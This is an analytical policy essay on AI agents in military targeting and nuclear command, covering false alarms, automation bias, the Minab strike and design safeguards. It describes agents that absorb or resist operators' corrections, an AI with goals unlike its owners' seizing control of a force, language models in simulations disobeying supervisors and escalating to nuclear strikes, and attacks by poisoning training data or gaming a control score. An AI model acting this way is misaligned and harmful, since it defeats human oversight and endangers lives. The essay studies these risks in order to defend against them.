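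Human doubt will not always stop a false alarm. Petrov admitted that he had been far from sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on. That would not have meant war by itself, since Petrov had no authority to launch anything and his superiors would have had to decide. The fairest reading is that independent checks were the main safeguard in 1979 and 1980, while in 1983 Petrov had to rely on his own judgement until a second kind of sensor could check the warning.

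### Better filters and more time

AI might have helped with some of these faults. Agahi suggests that it could spot unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment, and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. The filter that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force judges whether an object is a missile by its speed, shape and altitude. If a filter like that cut false alarms by 90% without missing more attacks, the probability that a single alarm in the example meant an attack would rise from 1% to about 9%.

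Some improvements don't need AI, however. Ordinary error-checking code could have caught the corrupted messages of 1980. The specialists at the 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for deciding where nuclear command should use AI, or for comparing AI with simpler changes that might achieve as much.

Cyber defence may be the most convincing use. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report puts the search for software weaknesses among the lower-risk applications, and Scharre and Depp named NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work was continuing. An agent that wrongly flags a weakness wastes some of an engineer's time. But attackers can also use AI to find weaknesses, and each new AI tool in the network gives them another target. They could, for instance, corrupt a warning model's training data.

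The biggest promised benefit is more time to decide. The President may have less than ten minutes in total, so if AI cut the assessment of an alarm from six minutes to two, the President could have four more minutes to think, ask questions or wait for the radars. Earlier detection would add more time. However, the gain disappears if the staff uses the faster assessment to ask for an earlier decision. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that quick analysis may encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. A panellist at the 2026 roundtable pointed out that slowness can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. The DIU call limits how long the software may take to display a threat but sets no minimum time for people to consider it.

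Even a perfect warning system would gain leaders less time than confidence in their second-strike force does.

### Little data and opaque summaries

Long thinks AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms, because the existing warning process is already highly automated and can draw on data from many past missile launches. This seems right for narrow detection software, and days without an attack also provide plenty of evidence about false alarms. Missed attacks are harder to test for, because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack. To be 95% confident that a system misses no more than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 300 realistic attacks without a miss. All of them would have to be simulated, and a simulation includes only what its designers expect an attack to look like.

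The data shortage is worse for tools that interpret an enemy's intentions or write plans. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought planning tools would need large amounts of data based on "ground truth" instead of theory. They judged AI riskiest where such data is scarce and people can't easily check it. A language model advising on nuclear options would have to rely heavily on doctrine, exercises and published strategy.

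The second problem is that people can't easily see how a model reached its conclusion. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest using event trees, a method from nuclear power stations, to trace an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Their example is an AI system that invents threat data. Backup systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may catch the error by checking the original data from the warning sensors. If the operators miss it too, the false data becomes the basis for a recommended strike.

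Suppose, again for illustration, that the backups miss one error in 100 and the operators miss one in 20 of those that remain. One error in 2,000 then reaches the recommendation stage. But if the operators see only an agent's summary of the data, with no sign of which parts the AI invented, they may miss nearly all the remaining errors, and the figure approaches one in 100. The tree shows a human check in the same place in both cases. Saltini and Pan accept that these probabilities would be very hard to estimate for a real system, but the method at least makes designers consider what information is available at each check.

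### Could automation make nuclear threats work?

So far the danger has been that a machine gives a leader wrong information. A state might also deliberately give a machine control over launch to frighten an opponent.

The Soviet Union set a partial precedent with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system built to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. If the system detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a junior official on duty. Long argues that Soviet leaders needed it because they had no clear line of succession and didn't trust the military with launch authority in advance. A future leader with the same problem might be tempted to use an AI that imitates their own judgement, though nobody knows whether such an AI is possible.

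Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about a more aggressive use. Nuclear threats often fail because carrying them out would be suicidal when the other side can retaliate, and would break the strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute is therefore probably bluffing. If a machine will launch automatically, carrying out the threat no longer depends on the leader's resolve, so the threat may be easier to believe.

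They tested the idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries such as the United Kingdom with nuclear attack if they help Estonia. When Russia automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

The survey is useful evidence, especially because it includes politicians, but it can't reproduce the pressures of a real crisis. The scenario also told respondents that the threat was automated. In reality, Russia would have to convince NATO that the machine existed and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off, and both would be hard to prove. Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have used the system to intimidate other countries.

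Even if automation makes threats more effective at deterring intervention, it can raise the overall risk of nuclear use. Suppose that under an ordinary threat NATO has a 60% chance of intervening, and Russia would then carry out its threat 2% of the time. The overall risk of nuclear use is 1.2%. Now suppose automation halves the chance of intervention to 30%, but the machine launches 95% of the time if NATO intervenes. The overall risk rises to 28.5%. Automation would have to reduce the chance of intervention to about 1.3% to bring the risk back to 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but any threat that gains its force from being hard to cancel has this problem.

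Successful automated threats could also lead other states to automate their own, or to assume the worst about a rival's secret systems and prepare to strike first. If two automated threats contradicted each other, neither government would be able to back down.

The calculation also assumes that the machine recognises an intervention correctly. Sensors can detect a missile launch by its heat, but "coming to Estonia's aid" has no such signature, so the system would need rules for whether to count a supply ship, a reconnaissance flight, or a swarm of drones that crosses the border because one of them missed a message. An officer who saw those drones could telephone NATO and ask what they were doing. An automatic system could include a similar step, but each chance to check would make the threat less automatic and therefore less frightening.

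## Why human approval may not amount to human control

A person who approves every action may still have little control over what happens. Suppose an officer's briefing leaves out the line about nuclear missiles. The officer could refuse to approve the attack on the truck-mounted missiles in the convoy plan, but approves it because the briefing gives no reason to refuse.

### What control requires

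A team of AI agents can weaken each of the five things a person needs to control a decision. The person needs authority to refuse or change the decision, and enough time to do so. They also need information from outside the system that recommended it, an understanding of how the system reached its recommendation, and the ability to make corrections that change what the system does.

| What the person needs | How a team of agents can weaken it |
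|---|---|
| Authority | Agents move drones and ships into position before the officer sees the plan, so refusing it has become costly |
| Time | Agents make proposals faster than people can read them |
| Independent information | The report, the summary and the critic's objections all rest on one database |
| Understanding | The reasons are scattered across many messages, and the last agent writes one tidy explanation |
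| Effective correction | One agent revises the plan while others keep working from the old version |

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for missing another. A day of review won't help an officer whose only source is the agents' own summary. The Pentagon has said that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself, but that addresses only authority, not the other four conditions.

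### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is the best public example of people approving AI-assisted decisions at high speed. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools cut tasks that took hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The transcript is in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same number. Some reports say instead that the Maven Smart System suggested about 1,000 targets that day, but Caine's count of targets struck doesn't establish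 that.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds:

$$\frac{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}{1{,}000\ \text{targets}} \approx 86\ \text{seconds per target}$$

No public source gives the number of reviewers, but if ten worked in parallel without a pause, they would have about 14 minutes for each target.

Some of the checking may have happened before that day. Caine described the strikes as the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that some older targets might not have been rechecked. An average of 14 minutes could therefore include very different cases, such as a missile base that analysts had watched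 for years and an old file that someone reopened briefly. The public record doesn't show how many targets fell into either group, or how many of them Maven had proposed.

The pace later slowed. Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, reports over 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day. At one target per strike, the same ten reviewers would have had about 40 minutes per target. But targets found during a war lack months of preparation, so the reviewers may have had to do more of the work in those 40 minutes.

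The software could process targets much faster than the campaign did. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), citing reporting by Katrina Manson, author of a book on Maven. At 5,000 a day, ten reviewers would have less than three minutes per target, and keeping the 14 minutes would require 50 reviewers. Manson believes the process already moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify and cross-check.

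Palantir's chief technology officer, as reported by Rudaw, says that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in about two weeks in 2026. With a 40-hour week, that is a fall from at least 50 hours of human work per target to about five minutes. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it does not compare the accuracy of the two sets of targets. If it is roughly right, though, most of the human attention each target once received is gone, and the final reviewer has to catch the errors that analysts used to catch during preparation.

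### The school at Minab

A primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the buildings hit on the first day. At least 157 people died at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but walls had separated it from the base for about a decade.

An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. Reviewers normally look at a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*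 (2026). Unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the record.

The process therefore seems to have had plenty of approvals but too little independent information. Several reviewers who consult the same wrong record add little beyond what one would, and the same is true of AI agents that share a source. The officers who cleared up the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 could get independent information by calling radar and satellite stations that the faults hadn't affected.

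Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists, and argue that AI would probably have spotted the school. Bloomberg later reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline goes further than that list of causes. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true if people left an error in the database and the software then passed it on as a target.

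The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Nothing public shows that a team of AI agents took part in the decision, so Minab is evidence about human review and only indirectly about agents. But agents would use the same databases, and a reviewer with 14 minutes would be unlikely to notice a nuclear unit listed as conventional.

### Why people accept bad advice

Even a reviewer with time and a second source of information may accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, for decades, mostly in aviation.

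*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task. All of them had accurate gauges throughout, and half also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

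Recent experiments use tasks closer to war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI leaned slightly against it, people with a little knowledge leaned towards trusting it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Armed forces that plan to give their officers a short course on AI may therefore bring them to the level of knowledge at which overtrust was worst.

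In another pair of experiments from 2024, Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were civilians in a simulation, and a trained officer might well resist more.

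Fewer experiments have used serving personnel, and one of the best of these measured overload rather than automation bias. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their performance and situational awareness fell significantly. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives little reason to expect military experience to cure automation bias. It concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

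Accurate software can make the problem worse. Suppose that one in 100 of the first day's targets was wrong. Each of the ten reviewers would see 99 correct targets and one wrong one in 24 hours of continuous work, and checking would seem a waste of time. A team of agents may make reviewers even more likely to approve, because a recommendation supported by an intelligence agent, a planner and a critic looks like the agreement of three colleagues. The experiments described here used one machine adviser at a time, so they can't show how strong that effect is.

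### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them with or without an operator's approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Patriot software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no access to the wider air picture. Their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. They had full authority to hold fire, but they had little time and almost nothing to check the software against.

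The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had by then kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, without meaning to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The safeguard depended on the officer, who didn't know that the order would cause the battery to fire.

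The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board also noted that, with about 41,000 allied flights and some 60 Patriot units, batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could produce a disaster. Patriot also did its main job well, successfully engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

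The Patriot missile system followed fixed rules and was not a team of AI agents. Its case shows that human approval can fail even with simpler machines, which people should find easier to understand.

### Six ways to lose control of an agent

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI agents add six kinds of failure that older automation had only in part or not at all. A drone that follows fixed waypoints, for example, can't misread a sentence or dispute a correction. The examples in the table are invented.

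| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator didn't intend | "Be careful around A" becomes a small penalty instead of a ban |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Told to stop following some trucks, it keeps watching their road "for traffic" |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement | It still treats the trucks as conventional after an officer has said that nobody knows |
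| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps, each with approval, add up to something nobody can undo | A lost radar, a broken link and vehicles behind submarines look like a disarming strike |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent falls out of date | The officer redirects drones that have already left the area |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent makes the others defensive, so they resist correction and look suspicious in turn | A drone behaves oddly, and its neighbours start to distrust orders that pass through it |

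Sahoo derives these failures from what agents can do, not from military incidents, and gives no evidence of how often they occur. Correction absorption is probably the most worrying for a headquarters because it is so hard to see. The agent acknowledges the order, so the operator moves on.

The proposed remedy is to stop asking whether a human is in control and to measure how much control there is from minute to minute. Each failure has its own measure between 0 and 1. The six measures cover:

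- how closely the agent's reading of its orders matches the operator's
- how much of a correction takes effect
- how close the agent's beliefs are to the operator's
- how much remains of a budget for actions that are hard to undo
- how recently the operator and the agent last compared notes
- what share of the swarm responds properly and follows its orders

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

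$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4, n_5, n_6)$$

As the score falls, the software outside the agent restricts what the agent may do.

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operation |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Closer monitoring |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Hold position, with human authorisation for every action |
| Below 0.2 | A fixed safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

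Using the lowest value makes sense because a drone that understands its orders perfectly but ignores corrections is not mostly under control. An average would hide that failure. The drawback is that the score depends only on the lowest measure, so it can't distinguish one bad measure from several. It also can't capture the combined effect when two measures fall together, although Sahoo says it does.

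### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with invented numbers for a hypothetical mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing.

| Minute | Event | Lowest measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | Correction, 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 23 | An opponent feeds in false sensor data, and three drones believe there is an important target nearby | Beliefs, 0.64 | 0.64 |
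| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time away | Beliefs, 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs and flags the false source | Budget for hard-to-undo actions, 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | The commander checks the state of every drone | Not given | 0.86 |

The drones drop to reversible actions at minute 28 and return to normal operation by minute 45, without abandoning the mission.

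The arithmetic at minute 28 doesn't match the rest. The measure for corrections is the share of the correction that took effect, divided by a target and capped at 1. At minute 28, Sahoo divides a share of 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67. At minutes 0 and 33, the shares of 0.92 and 0.88 appear in the score unchanged, as if the target were 1.

Using 1 throughout would make the correction measure 0.40 at minute 28. This would be the lowest of the six measures, so the score would fall from 0.58 to 0.40, on the border of the level at which a drone needs authorisation for every action. Using 0.6 throughout would raise only the starting score, from 0.92 to 0.95, and would leave every response level in Sahoo's story unchanged.

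The choice also affects the commander's alerts. The display gives an alert when the correction measure falls below 0.6, so there is none at 0.67, although the drone has ignored more than half of the order. With a target of 0.6, a drone could disregard up to 64% of a correction before triggering this alert. The swarm measure also stays at 1.0 at minute 28, when one drone in eight was not following its orders. By the paper's definition, it should probably have been 0.875, though this wouldn't have changed the overall score.

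These slips are easy to fix. A harder problem is that the score measures whether people and agents agree, not whether either is right. In the scenario, the commander suspects that the target is false, so the commander's beliefs differ from the drones'. If the commander had believed the false data too, this difference would not have lowered the score. At Minab, the database listed the school as a military building and the people believed it was one, so a score like this might have been close to 1 when the missiles were launched.

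Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real systems and will take up the operator's attention. An opponent could also try to push the score down so that the drones restrict themselves. Measurement is still useful, because a commander who knew that a drone had carried out only 40% of an order would be better informed than one who had seen only its acknowledgement.

### Who is responsible?

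Approval is also supposed to establish who is responsible for a decision, which is harder when many agents shape one recommendation. In the convoy plan, the warning about nuclear missiles could disappear even though every agent followed its instructions. Each company and office could then show that its part had worked as specified.

The usual test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without a given act, can also fail. If the intelligence agent and the summary agent would each have dropped the warning, fixing only one of them would not have prevented the attack. By that test neither caused the attack, though together they made it possible. Blame then tends to fall on the officer, whose signature is the only one on the plan. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The law may well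 hold the commander responsible anyway, but punishing the person who had the least information does little to prevent the next mistake.

The same difficulty arose in Minab without any AI agents. According to the Post, either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for keeping the school's entry up to date. In March it was still unclear who had approved the target. Three-star commanders usually approve such targets after lawyers review them.

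Poor records make this worse. The American military told investigators that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 case in Syria in which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander on the ground called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The role of AI became public only years later, and the military rejected the survivor's claim.

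### Can AI improve human judgement?

Supporters of these systems reasonably reply that human review was often poor before AI arrived. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, people can spend more time analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. It cites an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

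The exercise also shows how an army can lose the benefit by cutting too many staff. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each handles 100 times as much. Keeping 200 people would still cut the staff by 90%, and would give each target ten times as much human attention as a team of 20 could. Whether AI improves judgement therefore depends largely on how many people the army keeps.

AI may be more useful for finding reasons to doubt a target than for proposing more targets. Automatically comparing old and new satellite pictures might have revealed the walls around the school, and a web search might have found the school itself. Central Command seems to have drawn this lesson. Since the strike, its staff, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can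 now flag stale or inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases, so a person has to act on the flag.

Agents could also keep better records than people do. Software can store each message, source and change to a plan, while a hurried conversation between two officers may leave no trace. An investigator could use these records to find the step at which the warning disappeared. The military's reply to Airwars suggests that such records either don't exist for some strikes or can't be used to answer the simplest question about them. A complete log would also be too long for the officer to read before approving the plan, so it would help investigators more than the officer.

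It is not known whether AI has made American targeting more accurate overall. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction wouldn't prove that it caused the increase, because the number and kind of strikes also changed. A fair test would compare error rates for similar targets with and without the software, which would require the military to know which strikes had used it.

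## Safeguards in the design of systems and command

Besides requiring human approval, designers can build limits into the machines and the chain of command so that a bad order or a hacked agent does less damage. Nuclear forces have used such limits for decades, and some would suit AI agents.

### A large force with few people in it

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how an army passes orders down through "nodes", each of which turns a general order into more specific ones. An order to take an island eventually becomes an order to steer one ship to one position. The officers and soldiers whom AI would replace nearly always obey, but they occasionally question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A bad order from the top may therefore never reach most of the weapons.

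Automation could remove this protection from the bottom up. A pilot who directs uncrewed jets has wingmen that can't object. A lead drone could remove another layer of people by turning an order such as "suppress the air defenses in that sector" into tasks for a whole swarm. At the extreme, one person would command a network of machines that all obey. Whoever controlled the top node would control the whole force, whether that was a hacker, an insider planning a coup, or an AI system whose goals differed from its owners'. Torges argues that the danger begins well before this extreme, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force.

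Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, makes a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even dictators need soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, and machines loyal to one person would remove that need. Both arguments are theoretical and rest on assumptions about obedience, integration and shared software, some of which hold better than others.

Obedience is the weakest of these assumptions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that in 2025 simulations by Xu and others, some of the 12 language models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. This disobedience offers none of the protection of a soldier's refusal, because the models disobeyed by escalating. People are also a less reliable check than Torges's account may suggest, as the repeated reviews of the school at Minab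 showed. Human independence protects best against orders that are obviously wrong to the person receiving them.

Integration is still mostly at the planning stage. The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't yet operate, and the Pentagon hasn't finished its orchestrator contest. Alliances are further behind. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that NATO has largely made its members' machines work together, but hasn't settled whose rules apply when two allies share a kill chain and set different thresholds for lethal action. Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. That would help, though the present disagreement makes it harder for one node to control all the allies' weapons.

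The most realistic assumption is that headquarters share software. So many people use Maven that headquarters with no authority over one another can share a weakness. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that vendors also keep control of the definitions these platforms use to classify objects. If an update reclassified missile-warning radars as ordinary air-defence radars, every headquarters on the platform could receive the mistake at once. Such a common-cause error could do great harm without giving anyone control of the force.

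### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states already had to protect an overwhelming force that a handful of people control. Torges groups their solutions into three kinds.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost | Why a commander may resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command: the force acts only on genuine orders | Forged or altered orders | A unit with lost or outdated codes rejects a valid order | A unit that is cut off can't act |
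| Containment: no node can reach too much of the force | One hacked or faulty node | Duplicate systems, and slower movement of forces between groups | It limits how much one headquarters can direct |
| Soundness of command: someone can check the order itself | A reckless, illegal or mistaken order from the rightful commander | Delay, and the chance that the second person is unreachable | It limits the commander's own power |

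#### Genuine orders

To authenticate an order, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code. If someone has changed a word, the check fails. A serial number lets the receiver reject a valid order that an enemy has recorded and sent again later.

*Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes a night in a Cold War launch centre in Montana when an emergency message from the Pentagon ordered Blair and a crewmate to get ready to fire dozens of missiles. They opened their safe and took out the launch keys and authentication codes. With the codes, they could have checked whether a launch order was genuine, but not whether it was wise.

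Signed orders are harder to verify when agents rewrite them. Suppose a commander signs "be careful around A", and an orchestrator turns it into a small penalty and signs the result. Every drone will receive a validly signed order that the commander never intended. One remedy is to send the commander's signed words with each rewritten order, so that a later agent or person can compare them. This makes messages longer, and a second language model may misread the words in the same way as the first.

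#### Limits on reach

Some invented numbers show what containment does. Suppose one orchestrator controls 1,000 drones and has a 1% chance of being hacked during a crisis. Now split the drones among ten orchestrators, each with the same independent 1% chance. The chance of losing all 1,000 becomes negligible, but the chance of losing at least one group of 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or 9.6%. If all ten orchestrators run the same software, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw that opens every one of them, the chance of losing the whole force is back to at least 0.5%.

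This is a good trade against a coup, which needs most of the force, but a poor one near nuclear weapons, where a hundred drones over a submarine base could be enough to start a crisis. Designers should also limit where each group can go and what it can do near these weapons.

Torges thinks commanders have good reason to adopt both authentication and containment, since both help them keep control. This is convincing for authentication but less so for containment, because the Pentagon wants its orchestrator so that one operator can direct a large mixed fleet.

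#### Checks on the person in charge

Torges's third safeguard requires more than one party to commit the force, or lets subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Requiring more than one approval reduces reliability most when the approvers are hard to reach. If each officer is reachable 95% of the time, an order that needs one particular officer fails 5% of the time, and one that needs two particular officers fails almost 10% of the time. But if any two of three officers can approve it, the order fails only 0.7% of the time. The calculation assumes that the officers' links fail independently, so the three should not depend on the same satellite.

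Nuclear command is a weak model for this safeguard. Under the two-person rule, no single person can physically launch a weapon, but the US President alone can give the order. In China, that authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Leaders who won't share the decision with a machine probably won't want to share it with another person either. Davis (2019) urged the United States to put more emphasis on preventing "ill-informed or unwise" nuclear use as it modernises its system, in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* A single decision-maker is also a weakness in wartime. Killing the President might reduce the US ability to use its weapons until it was clear who had taken over, according to a commentary from LawAI.

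Machines could refuse illegal orders, but Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, points out two problems. Someone has to turn the law into rules a machine can apply, so the exact wording of those rules becomes critical. Legal orders can also have intolerable results. For example, an attack on a radar that serves both air defence and missile warning may be lawful, and a machine that checked only legality would allow it.

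Critics will also object that any check that takes time loses wars. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that after 2030, any military that insists on keeping humans in or on the loop will lose. Even if that is true of missile defence, it may not be true of hunting mobile launchers over several days, where an extra hour for review may make little difference.

### Keeping agents clear of nuclear forces

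American targeting staffs already use a no-strike list for places they must not attack and a restricted list for targets that need special permission or handling. A similar list could protect nuclear bases, warning radars, command links and submarine patrol areas. For agents, the list should also restrict overflight, jamming and following, because the twelve agents in the naval base example sent drones over missile submarines without attacking anything. Fixed software outside the agents should enforce the list, because an agent can reinterpret an instruction in a prompt.

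A no-strike list protects only the nuclear sites that planners know about. Mobile launchers are hard to list because they move and some can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An enemy that obtained the list would learn which of its nuclear sites had been found. An opponent that guessed the rules might also protect its conventional missiles by parking them beside nuclear ones. Commanders will therefore resist a long list, but a short one will leave some nuclear sites unprotected.

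Checking each action against a list also can't show that three permitted actions together look like a disarming strike. To catch such combinations, one office has to see the air, communications and undersea plans, including the secret ones, and be able to delay any of them. If each review took 30 minutes, one team working around the clock could do 48 a day, while the Iran campaign averaged about 355 strikes a day. The office would therefore have to concentrate on actions that affect warning, communications or possible nuclear forces. An agent could search all the plans for combinations like these, as long as people could add concerns it missed.

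This office should have at least one source of information that the planning agents don't use. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses the false report about the Chinese ship to show how little a human in the loop may help when the information is wrong. A commander who waits for a second source may lose the target and will feel that loss immediately, but won't see that the delay may have prevented a war.

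Keeping agents separate from NC3 would stop some faults from spreading. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists the ability to isolate a failing system as one mark of a lower-risk use of AI. Designers can cut direct links, or allow data to pass in only one direction. They need to guard more than the link that carries launch orders because, as Shanahan explains, American doctrine gives nuclear command five main functions, which include planning and monitoring as well as directing forces. A person can also bring an agent's summary into NC3 through a briefing, so the summary should keep a label showing that AI wrote it and which sources it used.

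### When vehicles lose contact

A safe state is what a system does by default when something fails. In a 1958 memorandum, the head of the US Air Force described a way to launch bombers on alert and be sure they would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. If the radio failed, no instruction would arrive and the bombers would not attack. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes the memorandum as one of the first known uses of "fail-safe" in nuclear operations.

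Drones need a similar rule because people can't step in when the links are down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, notes that armed forces need autonomy most in these conditions. But a safe state is harder to choose for a drone on patrol than for a bomber, as these invented cases show.

| Default | Where it works | How it can cause trouble |
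|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The way home is clear and there is enough fuel | An opponent can clear the area simply by jamming it |
| Hold position | Open sea or friendly territory | An underwater vehicle waits outside a submarine base |
| Continue the last order | Mapping a friendly coast | The vehicle goes on following a submarine after leaders have agreed to stop |
| Land or shut down | A training area | The opponent finds an unexplained machine beside a nuclear site |

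Withdrawing drones in the middle of a crisis can be dangerous, even though it seems the most peaceful choice. Suppose Blue's drones are watching Red's missile trucks when Red jams them, and they all fly home. Blue suddenly can't see whether Red is preparing to fire, so its commanders may want to attack while they still know roughly where the trucks are. Red, meanwhile, may think that Blue is clearing the area before a strike. Staying could also have alarmed Red, which might have feared that the drones were guiding weapons to the trucks.

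The right default depends on where a drone is and the stage of the crisis. A drone near a nuclear base could leave by a route that avoids other sensitive sites, while one over the convoy stays with the ships. Each drone can store these rules before take-off, and either a lost link or a low reading on Sahoo's control score could trigger them. The drones shouldn't all switch at once unless they have to. Blue could also use a hotline to tell Red that it had lost contact with its drones. A commander might refuse because the message would reveal that the jamming had worked, but without it Red would have to guess what had happened.

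### Fail-safe reviews

Safeguards may become less effective over time. In a fail-safe review, an independent group looks for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, and recommends changes. According to Berghofer, the United States has carried out two comprehensive fail-safe reviews and is the only nuclear-armed state known to have done any.

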